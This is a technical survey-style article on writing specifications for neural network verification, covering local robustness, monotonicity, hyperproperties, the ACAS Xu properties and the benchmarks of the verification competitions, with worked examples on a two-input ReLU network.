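# Specifying what neural networks should do: local robustness, monotonicity and the search for general-purpose properties

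## What it means to specify a neural network

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a given range. The field grew out of program verification, which has the same aim for software that people write by hand. A proof covers even the inputs nobody thought of trying, whereas a test covers one specific input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. Before anything can be proved, someone has to write down exactly which behaviours of the network are acceptable. That statement is the network's specification. It may consist of several properties, each an exactly stated requirement that a network either meets or violates.

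Some researchers think writing the specification is the harder half of the work. Albarghouthi (2021) agrees, writing in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that "the hard part is asking the right questions".

### A network as a function

For the purposes of verification, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. A network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of test images, takes 784 numbers, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and returns ten scores, one per digit. Its decision is the digit with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to the results. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined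 as max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the network follows a single linear formula within each region. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during verification.

The running example from here on is a network small enough to work out with a pencil:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + 0.2

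Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the decision is "accept" when g is above 0 and "reject" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.2), the first ReLU receives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the second receives 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. Both numbers are positive, so they pass through unchanged, and g = 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, which makes the decision "accept".

Even in a network this small, the weights may not show what the network is for. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give two networks with the same layout of two inputs and three hidden neurons. The weights of the first are all 0, 1 or −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a network trained to find the maximum, but whether it is correct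 depends on the requirement, which can't be read from the weights. It fails if the output must be the exact maximum. If an error of up to 0.25 is allowed, it passes on these three pairs of inputs and may or may not pass on the rest.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A property of a network consists of a precondition, which selects the inputs the property covers, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the outputs for those inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the pair as (Φ, Ψ) and defines the verification problem for a network N as checking whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x for which Φ(x) holds. Albarghouthi compares this form to Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for reasoning about ordinary programs.

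One of Albarghouthi's examples concerns a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid an intruder. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. The precondition selects situations in which the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft itself is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Roughly, the network should not advise strongly against doing nothing when the intruder is slow and far away. The property is exact but rather modest. It does not require the network to recommend doing nothing, since another manoeuvre might score lower, and it does not cover intruders closer than 55,947 feet.

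### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the network has the property. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition), or no answer. The small network g can illustrate all three outcomes.

Suppose the property is that g is at most 0.25 on every allowed input. The input (0.6, 0.2), where g = 0.3, is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

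Now suppose the property is that g never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each part of the formula separately. The difference x1 − x2 is at most 1, so the first ReLU contributes at most 1. The second ReLU subtracts at least 0. Adding the constant gives an upper bound of 1.2, which is too high to prove the property. The bound doesn't disprove the property either, because no input reaches it. The first ReLU equals 1 only at (1, 0), where the second ReLU subtracts 0.5. The quick method therefore returns "unknown".

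A more patient method splits the inputs into cases according to which ReLUs are active:

- If x1 is at most x2, the first ReLU is 0 and g is at most 0.2.
- If x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is at most 0.5, then g = x1 − x2 + 0.2, which is at most 0.7.
- If x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is above 0.5, the x1 terms cancel, leaving g = 0.7 − 2·x2, which is again at most 0.7.

These cases exhaust the inputs, so g never exceeds 0.7 and the property holds.

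Both methods are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property. Only the case-by-case method is also complete, meaning that it always settles the question given enough time. Papers define the two terms slightly differently, though the difference matters little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier's proofs and counterexamples both to be correct, while the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats a false alarm as a failure of completeness.

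For ReLU networks a complete method always exists, at least for properties that linear inequalities can express. Bollig shows how to translate such a network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide whether any sentence is true. The formula splits each ReLU into two cases. Either its input is at most zero and its output is zero, or its input is positive and its output equals its input. The aircraft networks have 300 neurons, which gives more than 10^90 combinations of cases, though most of them never occur. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) classifies the general problem as NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools combine the two approaches in a scheme called branch and bound, which computes quick bounds first and splits into cases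 only where the bounds are too loose.

A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong answers if it is programmed incorrectly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on a yearly contest whose scoring reflects how much wrong answers matter: a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main track and had one answer listed under "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. The fourth-placed tool settled 2,637 and had 94 listed. Since the list combines wrong verdicts with counterexamples that a tool failed to supply, it does not show how many proofs were false. False proofs are hard to count in any case, because although running the network exposes a bad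 counterexample, there is no easy way to check a reported proof when no other tool can find a counterexample, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes.

Rounding adds a difficulty that debugging can't remove, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks compute with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues concede that when a counterexample is extremely close to the boundary of a property, whether it violates the property can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

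### One run or two

All the properties so far concern a single run of the network, meaning one input and the output it produces. Many reasonable requirements involve more than one run. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bank's credit-screening model. The requirement that a person with no income be denied a loan is a property of single runs, because one approved applicant with no income is enough to refute it. But checking that a person who was denied a loan would still be denied if their income fell requires comparing two runs.

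No single run can violate the requirement that a higher income never hurts an applicant. It may be sensible for the model to reject an applicant who earns 30,000. If the bank is generous, it may also be sensible to approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns 20,000, but the two decisions together are indefensible. The requirement is therefore a 2-safety property, meaning that a single pair of runs can violate it. It is also a case of monotonicity, which is roughly the demand that increasing a chosen input never lowers the output.

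The terminology comes from computer security, where researchers call any property of several runs taken together a hyperproperty. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a k-safety property as one whose violations never involve more than k runs. In the standard security example, which *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) repeats, two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same observable output, whatever the secret inputs are, because a difference would leak information about those secrets.

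Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite set of runs. One of Bollig's exercises is to write a formula stating that a network never gives two different inputs the same output. A single pair of inputs can refute this, so it is a 2-safety property. Another exercise is to write a formula stating that every possible output arises from some input. No finite set of runs can refute this, because a missing output might still appear in the next run.

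Local robustness, the requirement that the decision stay the same within a chosen distance of one given input, is hard to classify in this scheme. It seems to compare two runs, and Christakis and colleagues count robustness among the 2-safety properties. But when the given input is fixed in advance, one run of the network determines its decision there before the search begins, and the verifier has only one unknown input to consider. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats local robustness as a plain safety property and keeps the word "relational" for requirements on several runs. This division is more useful for verification, since a search over pairs has twice as many unknowns.

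### The comparison with ordinary software

People who verify ordinary programs also struggle to write specifications, but they can start with properties that almost every program should have. These include freedom from data races, in which two threads use the same memory location at the same time and at least one writes to it, so that the result depends on timing. They also include freedom from deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and from memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. A verification engineer can require all of these without knowing what the program does. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), a paper on verifying large codebases, separates such safety properties from functional properties, which are particular to each implementation. It gives the example of a sorting algorithm, whose result must be a sorted permutation of the input.

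Shared properties have let software verification researchers work on the same problems. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) describes a competition with 33,353 verification tasks for C programs, which together use six specifications: reachability, memory safety, memory cleanup, overflows, termination and data races. Only reachability, which is whether a program can reach a point that somebody has marked as an error, depends on knowledge of the particular program. By 2026, the organisers were naming the competition's basic categories by programming language and property, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026).

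These are general-purpose properties, meaning that people can state them, and want them, in many applications without describing the whole task. They eliminate a whole class of faults, but they do not make a program correct. For example, a payroll program free of data races can still pay everybody the wrong amount.

Every feed-forward neural network trivially satisfies the same list of requirements, and that includes dangerous networks. A feed-forward network, the standard kind in which numbers pass from layer to layer and never loop back, performs a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and activations, so it always terminates and has no threads of its own to race or deadlock. (The software that executes it may have such faults, but they have nothing to do with the trained weights.) Networks therefore need their own list, which is short so far. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes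 that research has concentrated on a restricted class of properties, most notably local robustness.

### Five tests for a candidate

A property that could do for networks what memory safety does for programs would have to pass five tests.

1. Somebody can state it without describing the whole task. "The network labels every picture of a dog as a dog" fails, because the statement needs a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog.
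2. Many applications need it. The aircraft property fails. It is exact and well worth proving, and a bank has no use for it.
3. It rules out some bad networks. Termination fails, for the reason just given.
4. A verifier can check it on networks of a useful size, in a tolerable time.
5. Developers can train a network towards it or build it into the network's design.

Requiring a property to rule out some bad networks is a deliberately weak requirement, and a useless network can still satisfy the property. For instance, a model that denies a loan to every applicant satisfies the 2-safety property from the bank example, because it never approves anyone after a fall in income. This doesn't count against the property, just as the faulty payroll program doesn't count against freedom from data races.

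How fully a verifier can check a property depends on the tool and the network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition began with six image classifiers that its proposer had trained to be provably robust. The proposer ran the tool that later won the competition on 60,000 local robustness questions about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool left 2,994 questions, or about 5%, unresolved. For one of the six networks, the share was 14%.

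The last test matters because finding a counterexample does not fix the fault. Programmers can avoid most memory errors by writing in a language whose rules exclude them, without needing a verifier at run time or afterwards. NSA (2025), a joint publication by the US National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency, urges them to do this because memory safety affects all software development. The closest equivalent for a network is an architecture in which no choice of weights can violate the property. A weaker remedy is to penalise violations during training, which makes them rarer, but a verifier is still needed to establish whether any remain.

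## Why most trained networks have no specification beyond their data

Developers usually train a network without ever writing down, in exact terms, what it should do. They collect examples, which are pairs of an input and the output they want for it, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the pairs well. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the properties that researchers have stated for networks, write the quantity that training minimises as

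L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xi, yi)) + λ · R(w)

Here w are the weights, the m pairs (xi, yi) are the examples, ℓ measures the error on one example, and R(w) is a penalty of strength λ that favours simpler networks. The formula contains no requirement about inputs other than these examples.

Several groups of researchers think the lack of a specification has deeper causes than haste. Put together, their reasons form an argument in four steps:

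1. People turn to learning when they have examples of a task but cannot write the rule for doing it.
2. The inputs are often raw measurements, such as pixels, which mean nothing one at a time, so nobody can describe a situation as a condition on them.
3. Examples settle what the network should do on those examples and nowhere else.
4. For a new input, then, there is no exact statement of the right output, and a verifier has nothing to prove.

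The argument works well for networks that process images or text, but much less well for networks that steer aircraft or predict the state of a power grid.

### Tasks without a written rule

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the traditional view that machine learning is for problems with plenty of example data but "no general algorithm for computing outputs from inputs". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, think that writing a specification for a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to pass for a human. Recognising pedestrians is a task of this kind, because the standard of correctness is what a person would see in the picture, and nobody has a formula for that.

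But a condition for recognising an acceptable answer is often far easier to write than a rule for producing the right one. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the yearly verification competition that contains networks that predict how to run an electrical grid. Its specification uses constraints that any solution has to meet, so it needs no formula for the best solution. The net power at each node must equal the flow in the lines connected to it, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. The property to verify is that the worst violation of these constraints stays below a tolerance.

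A property may also cover only one aspect of the task. A bank can require that a higher income never hurts an applicant without having a rule for who deserves a loan. The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues lists several kinds of partial requirement, among them robustness, monotonicity, fairness and invariance. An example of invariance is that a car detector's answer should not change when the car moves to another part of the picture, though invariances of this kind are typically specific to one domain. The survey also mentions networks trained to do the work of ordinary programs, such as sorting a list. The complete traditional specification is available for these networks, so the first step of the argument is false for them.

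Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose to avoid the problem by specifying the whole machine instead of the network inside it. Their example is a self-driving car. Anybody can require that the car keep a minimum distance from other objects while it moves. The 2018 survey writes this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the vehicle, and Δ is the minimum distance. The requirement is exact, and it is what people care about. But proving it requires a model of everything around the car, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model should contain. The requirement also does not translate into a property of the network. The survey reports deriving constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but it treats them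 as guidance on where to search for counterexamples rather than as a specification. Specifying the whole car is worth doing, but it is little help to someone who wants to verify only the network.

### Inputs that mean nothing on their own

A condition such as "the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away" is one inequality on one input, but "the picture contains a pedestrian" can't be written that way because no single pixel shows whether it is true. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, the field concentrates on local robustness because it is still well defined for high-dimensional inputs such as images or text, where specifying the network's function is often impractical or impossible.

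Seshia and colleagues suggest a workaround, though it has a drawback. They describe a scene by features that people understand, such as the positions of cars and cyclists, and treat the picture as the output of a rendering procedure R applied to the description s. The property then requires that if two descriptions s and s′ are similar, the network gives similar outputs on the pictures R(s) and R(s′).

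Two of the competition's benchmarks use a version of this idea. In one, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The two are joined into a single network with five inputs. The property is that when the requested distance lies in a small range, the estimate lies in a slightly wider one. The other benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings.

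The drawback is that the generator is itself a trained network. A proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and no verifier checks whether those resemble what a real camera would record.

### What the examples leave open

The small network g from the previous section can show how little a set of examples fixes. Suppose its developer had four examples: accept (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0), reject (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The network g gets all four right. So does a simpler one:

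h(x1, x2) = 0.7 − 2·x2

But on the input (0.1, 0.5), g returns 0.1 and accepts, while h returns −0.3 and rejects. The examples give no reason to prefer either answer. The two networks disagree on about 6% of the square of possible inputs, and more examples would shrink that region only if some fell inside it.

Developers hold back some examples and test the trained network on them. This catches networks that have merely memorised their training data, but it doesn't always separate g from h. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this at scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Within a group, the networks scored almost equally on the usual test set, but their scores diverged on slightly different kinds of input, such as pixelated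 photographs or retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The paper calls this problem underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return many networks with equally good test scores, and the scores don't determine which one the developer gets.

The 2026 competition has a milder example. Two traffic-sign networks score 96.45% and 95.28% on German signs, but on Chinese signs of the same classes the first drops to 81.50% and the second to 83.90%, so their order reverses. The networks also differ in design and image size, which makes the comparison less clean than one between networks that differ only in random seed. Still, nobody could have predicted the reversal from the German scores.

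Examples cannot express some requirements. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that robustness applies to all inputs near a given one, and nearly all of those are missing from any data set.

### Correctness as a probability

The last step of the argument, that no exact statement about new inputs exists, is too strong as it stands. Test accuracy supports just such a statement. Let D be the probability distribution from which inputs x and their correct labels y come. A developer can require that

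Pr[f(x) = y] ≥ 0.97 for (x, y) drawn from D

and check the requirement by sampling. A network f that labels 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures correctly has a true accuracy that very probably lies between 97.7% and 98.3%, provided that the test pictures really came from D. This is a specification, and for many products it is the only one.

It is a weak specification because it limits how many errors the network makes but not which inputs they occur on, so all the errors may fall on one rare kind of input. The specification also depends entirely on D. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, g and h agree about 94% of the time, but if every input has x1 below 0.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.55, they never agree.

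Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks: A Probabilistic and Practical Approach*, think that probability is nevertheless the right form for requirements on networks. Their case concerns robustness. Demanding it for every possible input is too strict, they argue, since practical networks are unlikely to pass, and most inputs in the real world do not come from an adversary. Their alternative is to draw two inputs x and x′ from D and require that

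Pr[ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − η

When two inputs lie within ε of each other, the outputs should differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with a failure probability of at most η. The definition is exact, and a network can satisfy it even if some pairs violate the bound. But it can't be judged true or false until someone specifies the input distribution D. And if an attacker chooses the inputs, the attacker also controls the distribution, so a small η gives no assurance.

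Nobody can define D exactly for pictures or text. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs a network will meet in use the data manifold. They think a specification should cover only those inputs, since there is no reason to demand particular behaviour on pictures that never occur. In most cases the manifold has no precise mathematical definition, so the usual substitute is a small region around each example in the data set, which turns the examples into local robustness questions. Seshia and colleagues hope instead that people will describe D in probabilistic programming languages, in which a short program generates random scenes. This works for scenes that come from a simulator, but not for photographs that customers upload.

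### ACAS Xu, where engineers wrote properties

The best-known exception to the shortage is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the source of the aircraft property in the previous section. Its designers used an explicit mathematical model of encounters, rather than examples, to work out the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a concern on certified aircraft hardware, so they trained networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test one of the first verifiers that could handle them.

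Seven quantities describe a situation. Two of them determine which of 45 networks to use. These are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, which the designers rounded to one of nine values. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, which are the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories. One is "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and the others are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

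Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition consists of five conditions:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, where 0 is dead ahead.
- The intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, where π, about 3.14, is the exact opposite direction.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
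- The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Few people would dispute this requirement, because at these speeds the distance between the aircraft reaches zero in less than a second. Katz and colleagues applied it to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for aircraft that were previously clear of conflict and have at least a minute until they lose vertical separation, presumably because one is then well above the other.

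There were ten such properties, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. The appendix of *Reluplex* gives all ten in numerical form, and the 2026 competition still uses them.

The results show that a formal property can itself be wrong. The verifier proved properties 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 on every network tested. It proved property 1 on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that the networks were fine. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even though the intruder is far away. Property 8 also failed, but this time the developers blamed the network and planned to retrain it. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the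 lookup table that they had already seen in simulations. The verifier returns the same kind of answer in both cases, so someone who knows about aircraft has to judge whether the network or the property is wrong.

The 2017 verifier could not resolve Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. *The CAISAR Platform* reports that nnenum, a later tool, found a counterexample in 119 seconds.

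These properties could be written partly because the inputs are physical quantities with units, so a phrase like "straight ahead" becomes a narrow range of one number. The lookup table was probably just as important. The designers already had a rule and used learning only to compress it, which is the reverse of the situation in the first step of the shortage argument. They had some reason for not simply requiring the network to copy the table, since the table covers only separate points and the smoother network sometimes performs better.

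Even so, the ten properties are far from a complete specification. Property 7 covers the whole range of the five inputs, but property 3 covers only about one forty-millionth of it by volume. Volume is a crude measure of coverage, since a head-on encounter matters more than most. But a network can still give bad advice between the regions that the properties describe without violating any of them.

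A benchmark can also check a property in cases it was not meant to cover. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, following later work by the same researchers. It therefore includes cases that the 2017 paper deliberately left out, such as property 3 for aircraft that are a minute or more from losing vertical separation. A counterexample in one of these cases is a correct answer in the competition, but it may not indicate a fault in the network.

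### Physical laws as properties

Physics can provide a property even when there is no lookup table. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, considered a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction. The network receives the pendulum's present position and speed and returns its position and speed a moment later. Writing the energy of a state as

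E = m·g·height + ½·m·speed²

where m is the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, they required that the predicted state never have more energy than the present one. Without friction the two energies would have to be equal. With it, the pendulum can only lose energy.

A network can satisfy the property and still be useless, for example by always predicting a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point. But the property rules out predictions that add energy. This matters when a program repeatedly feeds the predictions back into the network, because small gains at each step add up until the predicted pendulum speeds up on its own. Checking the property required new methods because the energy formula contains a square and most verifiers accepted only linear conditions on the outputs.

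Energy conservation is closer to general-purpose than an ACAS Xu property, because it applies to learned models of many physical systems. But it applies only to physical systems, and each system needs its own formula for E.

### What the verification competitions test

The yearly competitions roughly show which properties researchers manage to state. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related verification questions, and the competition reports reproduce the proposers' descriptions. The table sorts the benchmarks in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues and in the report on the previous year by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Local robustness here includes any requirement that the decision stay the same when a given input changes slightly, whether through pixel noise, a small camera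 movement or a rewording of a sentence.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 10 | 11 | 2,227 |
| Properties of one application | 7 | 7 | 622 |
| A mixture of the two | 2 | 2 | 182 |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 3 | 192 |
| No published description | 3 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

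Local robustness accounts for 62% of the competition's questions in 2026, and properties specific to one application account for 17%. A single benchmark on sentence classifiers contributes 1,080 of the local robustness questions, and without it their share falls to 45%. The gap is smaller when counted by benchmark, with 11 for local robustness and 7 for application-specific properties, although one of the 7, which uses generated pictures of vehicles, could arguably go in another category. Local robustness dominates, but the common complaint that researchers verify little else is exaggerated, at least for the competition.

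Comparisons between runs are much rarer. In 2025 no benchmark consisted mainly of them. One benchmark, on networks for database and video-streaming systems, included the requirement that a larger input produce a larger output. Another, on the remaining life of aircraft parts, tested monotonicity only around given inputs. Two benchmarks added in 2026, judging by their names, seem to test whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone and whether pairs of them are equivalent. They have 50 questions each, under 3% of the total. Both depend on a new version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, which is the first in which a property can refer to several networks or to several runs of one. Fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in the main track, so they went into the secondary one.

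The tools themselves did well in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. It settled 94% of that track's 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and scored highest on all six benchmarks in the secondary track. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in about two months with an AI coding agent, came second in both tracks. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46% of the main track's questions.

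Benchmark proposers choose networks that verifiers have some hope of handling, so the competition does not show that verifiers are now good enough and only the specifications are missing. For the vision transformer benchmark, for instance, the proposers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. The largest image classifier in the competition, with 138 million weights, appears in only 18 questions.

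The two groups of benchmarks in the table also differ closely in line with their networks' inputs. Networks in the seven benchmarks with properties specific to one application have at most 402 inputs, and most have six or fewer. These inputs are quantities such as speeds, angles and electrical loads or, in the two benchmarks with generated pictures, the numbers that control the generator. Networks in the local robustness benchmarks have from 784 to about 150,000 inputs, apart from the sentence classifiers, which have 30. Those 30 numbers come from a language model's encoding of the sentence and mean as little individually as pixels do. Proposers mostly wrote properties about the task when they could say what each input meant. Otherwise, they took an example whose label they trusted and required the network to make the same decision for nearby inputs.

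## Local robustness: the default property and its limits

Written as a formula, local robustness for a network f, a given input x0 and a radius ε is the requirement that

class(f(x)) = class(f(x0)) for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε

Here class(f(x)) is the class with the highest score, and ‖x − x0‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Researchers most often use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets all the pixels of an image change at once, each becoming up to two steps lighter or darker on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Many papers replace class(f(x0)) with the correct label of x0, so the network must also classify x0 correctly.

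### Why this property became the default

A developer needs only a labelled example, a distance measure and a radius to state the property, so a test set of 10,000 images also supplies 10,000 verification questions. Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property because it depends on where the data points lie, not on what they represent.

Albarghouthi writes that robustness is the most-studied correctness property because it is "generic in nature" and because deep networks are notoriously fragile. An attacker can often find an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the network errs. Albarghouthi mentions a lightly vandalized stop sign that a car may miss and a malicious program that a detector might fail to flag after a minor edit. The stop sign fits the usual definition rather badly, since vandalism changes a few pixels a lot, while a small ℓ∞ radius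 allows only slight changes to each pixel.

### Variants and how they relate

Researchers have used the word "robustness" for several different requirements. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separate four of them. Each applies to every x within distance ε of x0:

- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score.
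- Standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ, so the outputs change by at most a fixed amount δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖, so the outputs change by at most L times as much as the input.
- Strong classification robustness: the network gives the correct class a probability above η.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε. If L is 10 and the radius ε is 0.1, the output can't change by more than 1. The converse fails because standard robustness doesn't limit how abruptly the output changes within the radius. A network can satisfy it with δ = 1 even if its output jumps by 0.9 when the input moves by 0.001. Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 would allow a change of at most 0.01 for the same input movement.

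Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5, because no other class can be more probable. The implication does not hold with η = 0.4, because the correct class might get a probability of 42% and a wrong one 45%.

Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an unclear handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% flips the decision to 9, although the output barely changes. If a small change instead raises the probability to 91%, the output changes a lot but the decision stays the same. Casadio and colleagues favour standard robustness in both cases. They advise against the two classification versions because these forbid the decision from changing even near a genuine boundary between classes.

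The definitions also gave different results in experiments. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images at a radius of 0.1. A traffic-sign network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 97% of the images but classification robustness on only 4.5%. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image, but that test was much stricter. With L = 10, it allowed the outputs to change by at most 1 within the region, whereas the test of standard robustness allowed a change of up to 10 (δ = 10).

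Most verification questions still use the same-decision form, despite the advice. It doesn't require choosing a second number, δ, and few people could say what δ should be for a picture of a road sign. Casadio and colleagues themselves rate the same-decision form the easiest to interpret.

*Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) defines variants of local robustness that take account of confidence. A network's confidence in a class is the percentage it assigns to that class after the softmax function turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to 100.

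- Relaxed robustness ignores a change of decision if the confidence in the new class is below a threshold τ. One network recognised a horse with 86% confidence, and slight noise turned the picture into a "deer" with 24%. No noise within the radius produced a confident mistake, so the network passed with τ = 80%.
- Strong robustness, in their sense, applies when the confidence in the original decision is at least τ1. Every nearby input must then keep the decision with a confidence above τ2. A picture of a ship violated it when the confidence fell from 96% to 22%, although the decision never changed.
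- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to change by less than τ.

The ordinary same-decision property implies relaxed robustness. Strong robustness implies the ordinary property only for inputs whose original confidence reaches τ1, because it does not constrain the others. Smoothness resembles standard robustness and shares its weakness, since a drop in confidence from 51% to 49% is smooth and can still flip the decision.

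Confidence involves exponentials, which most verifiers can't handle exactly. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the threshold with a minimum gap between the two highest scores. For τ = 80%, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A proof based on the gap is sound, but a counterexample is less informative because, with ten classes, this gap guarantees only that its confidence is at least 31%. The researchers then add a few layers to the network to combine all the conditions into a single output. For example, several quantities are all at most zero exactly when the sum of their ReLUs is zero. An unmodified verifier can then check any of these variants.

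### Checking one region

The small network g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + 0.2 accepts the input (0.6, 0.2), where g = 0.3. For this decision to be robust at a radius of 0.1, the network must also accept every input with x1 from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3.

The cheapest check is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each number through the network, one layer at a time:

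1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. g lies between 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so the method proves nothing. An output of −0.1 would require x1 to be 0.5 in the first ReLU and 0.7 in the second, which is impossible. Interval propagation misses this because it keeps only the two ranges and not their dependence on the same inputs.

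Keeping the formulas solves the problem. Both ReLUs are active throughout the region, so the x1 terms cancel and g = 0.7 − 2·x2. With x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, the true range of g is 0.1 to 0.5, so the property holds. The property fails at a radius of 0.2 because the region then includes (0.8, 0.4), where g = 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.1.

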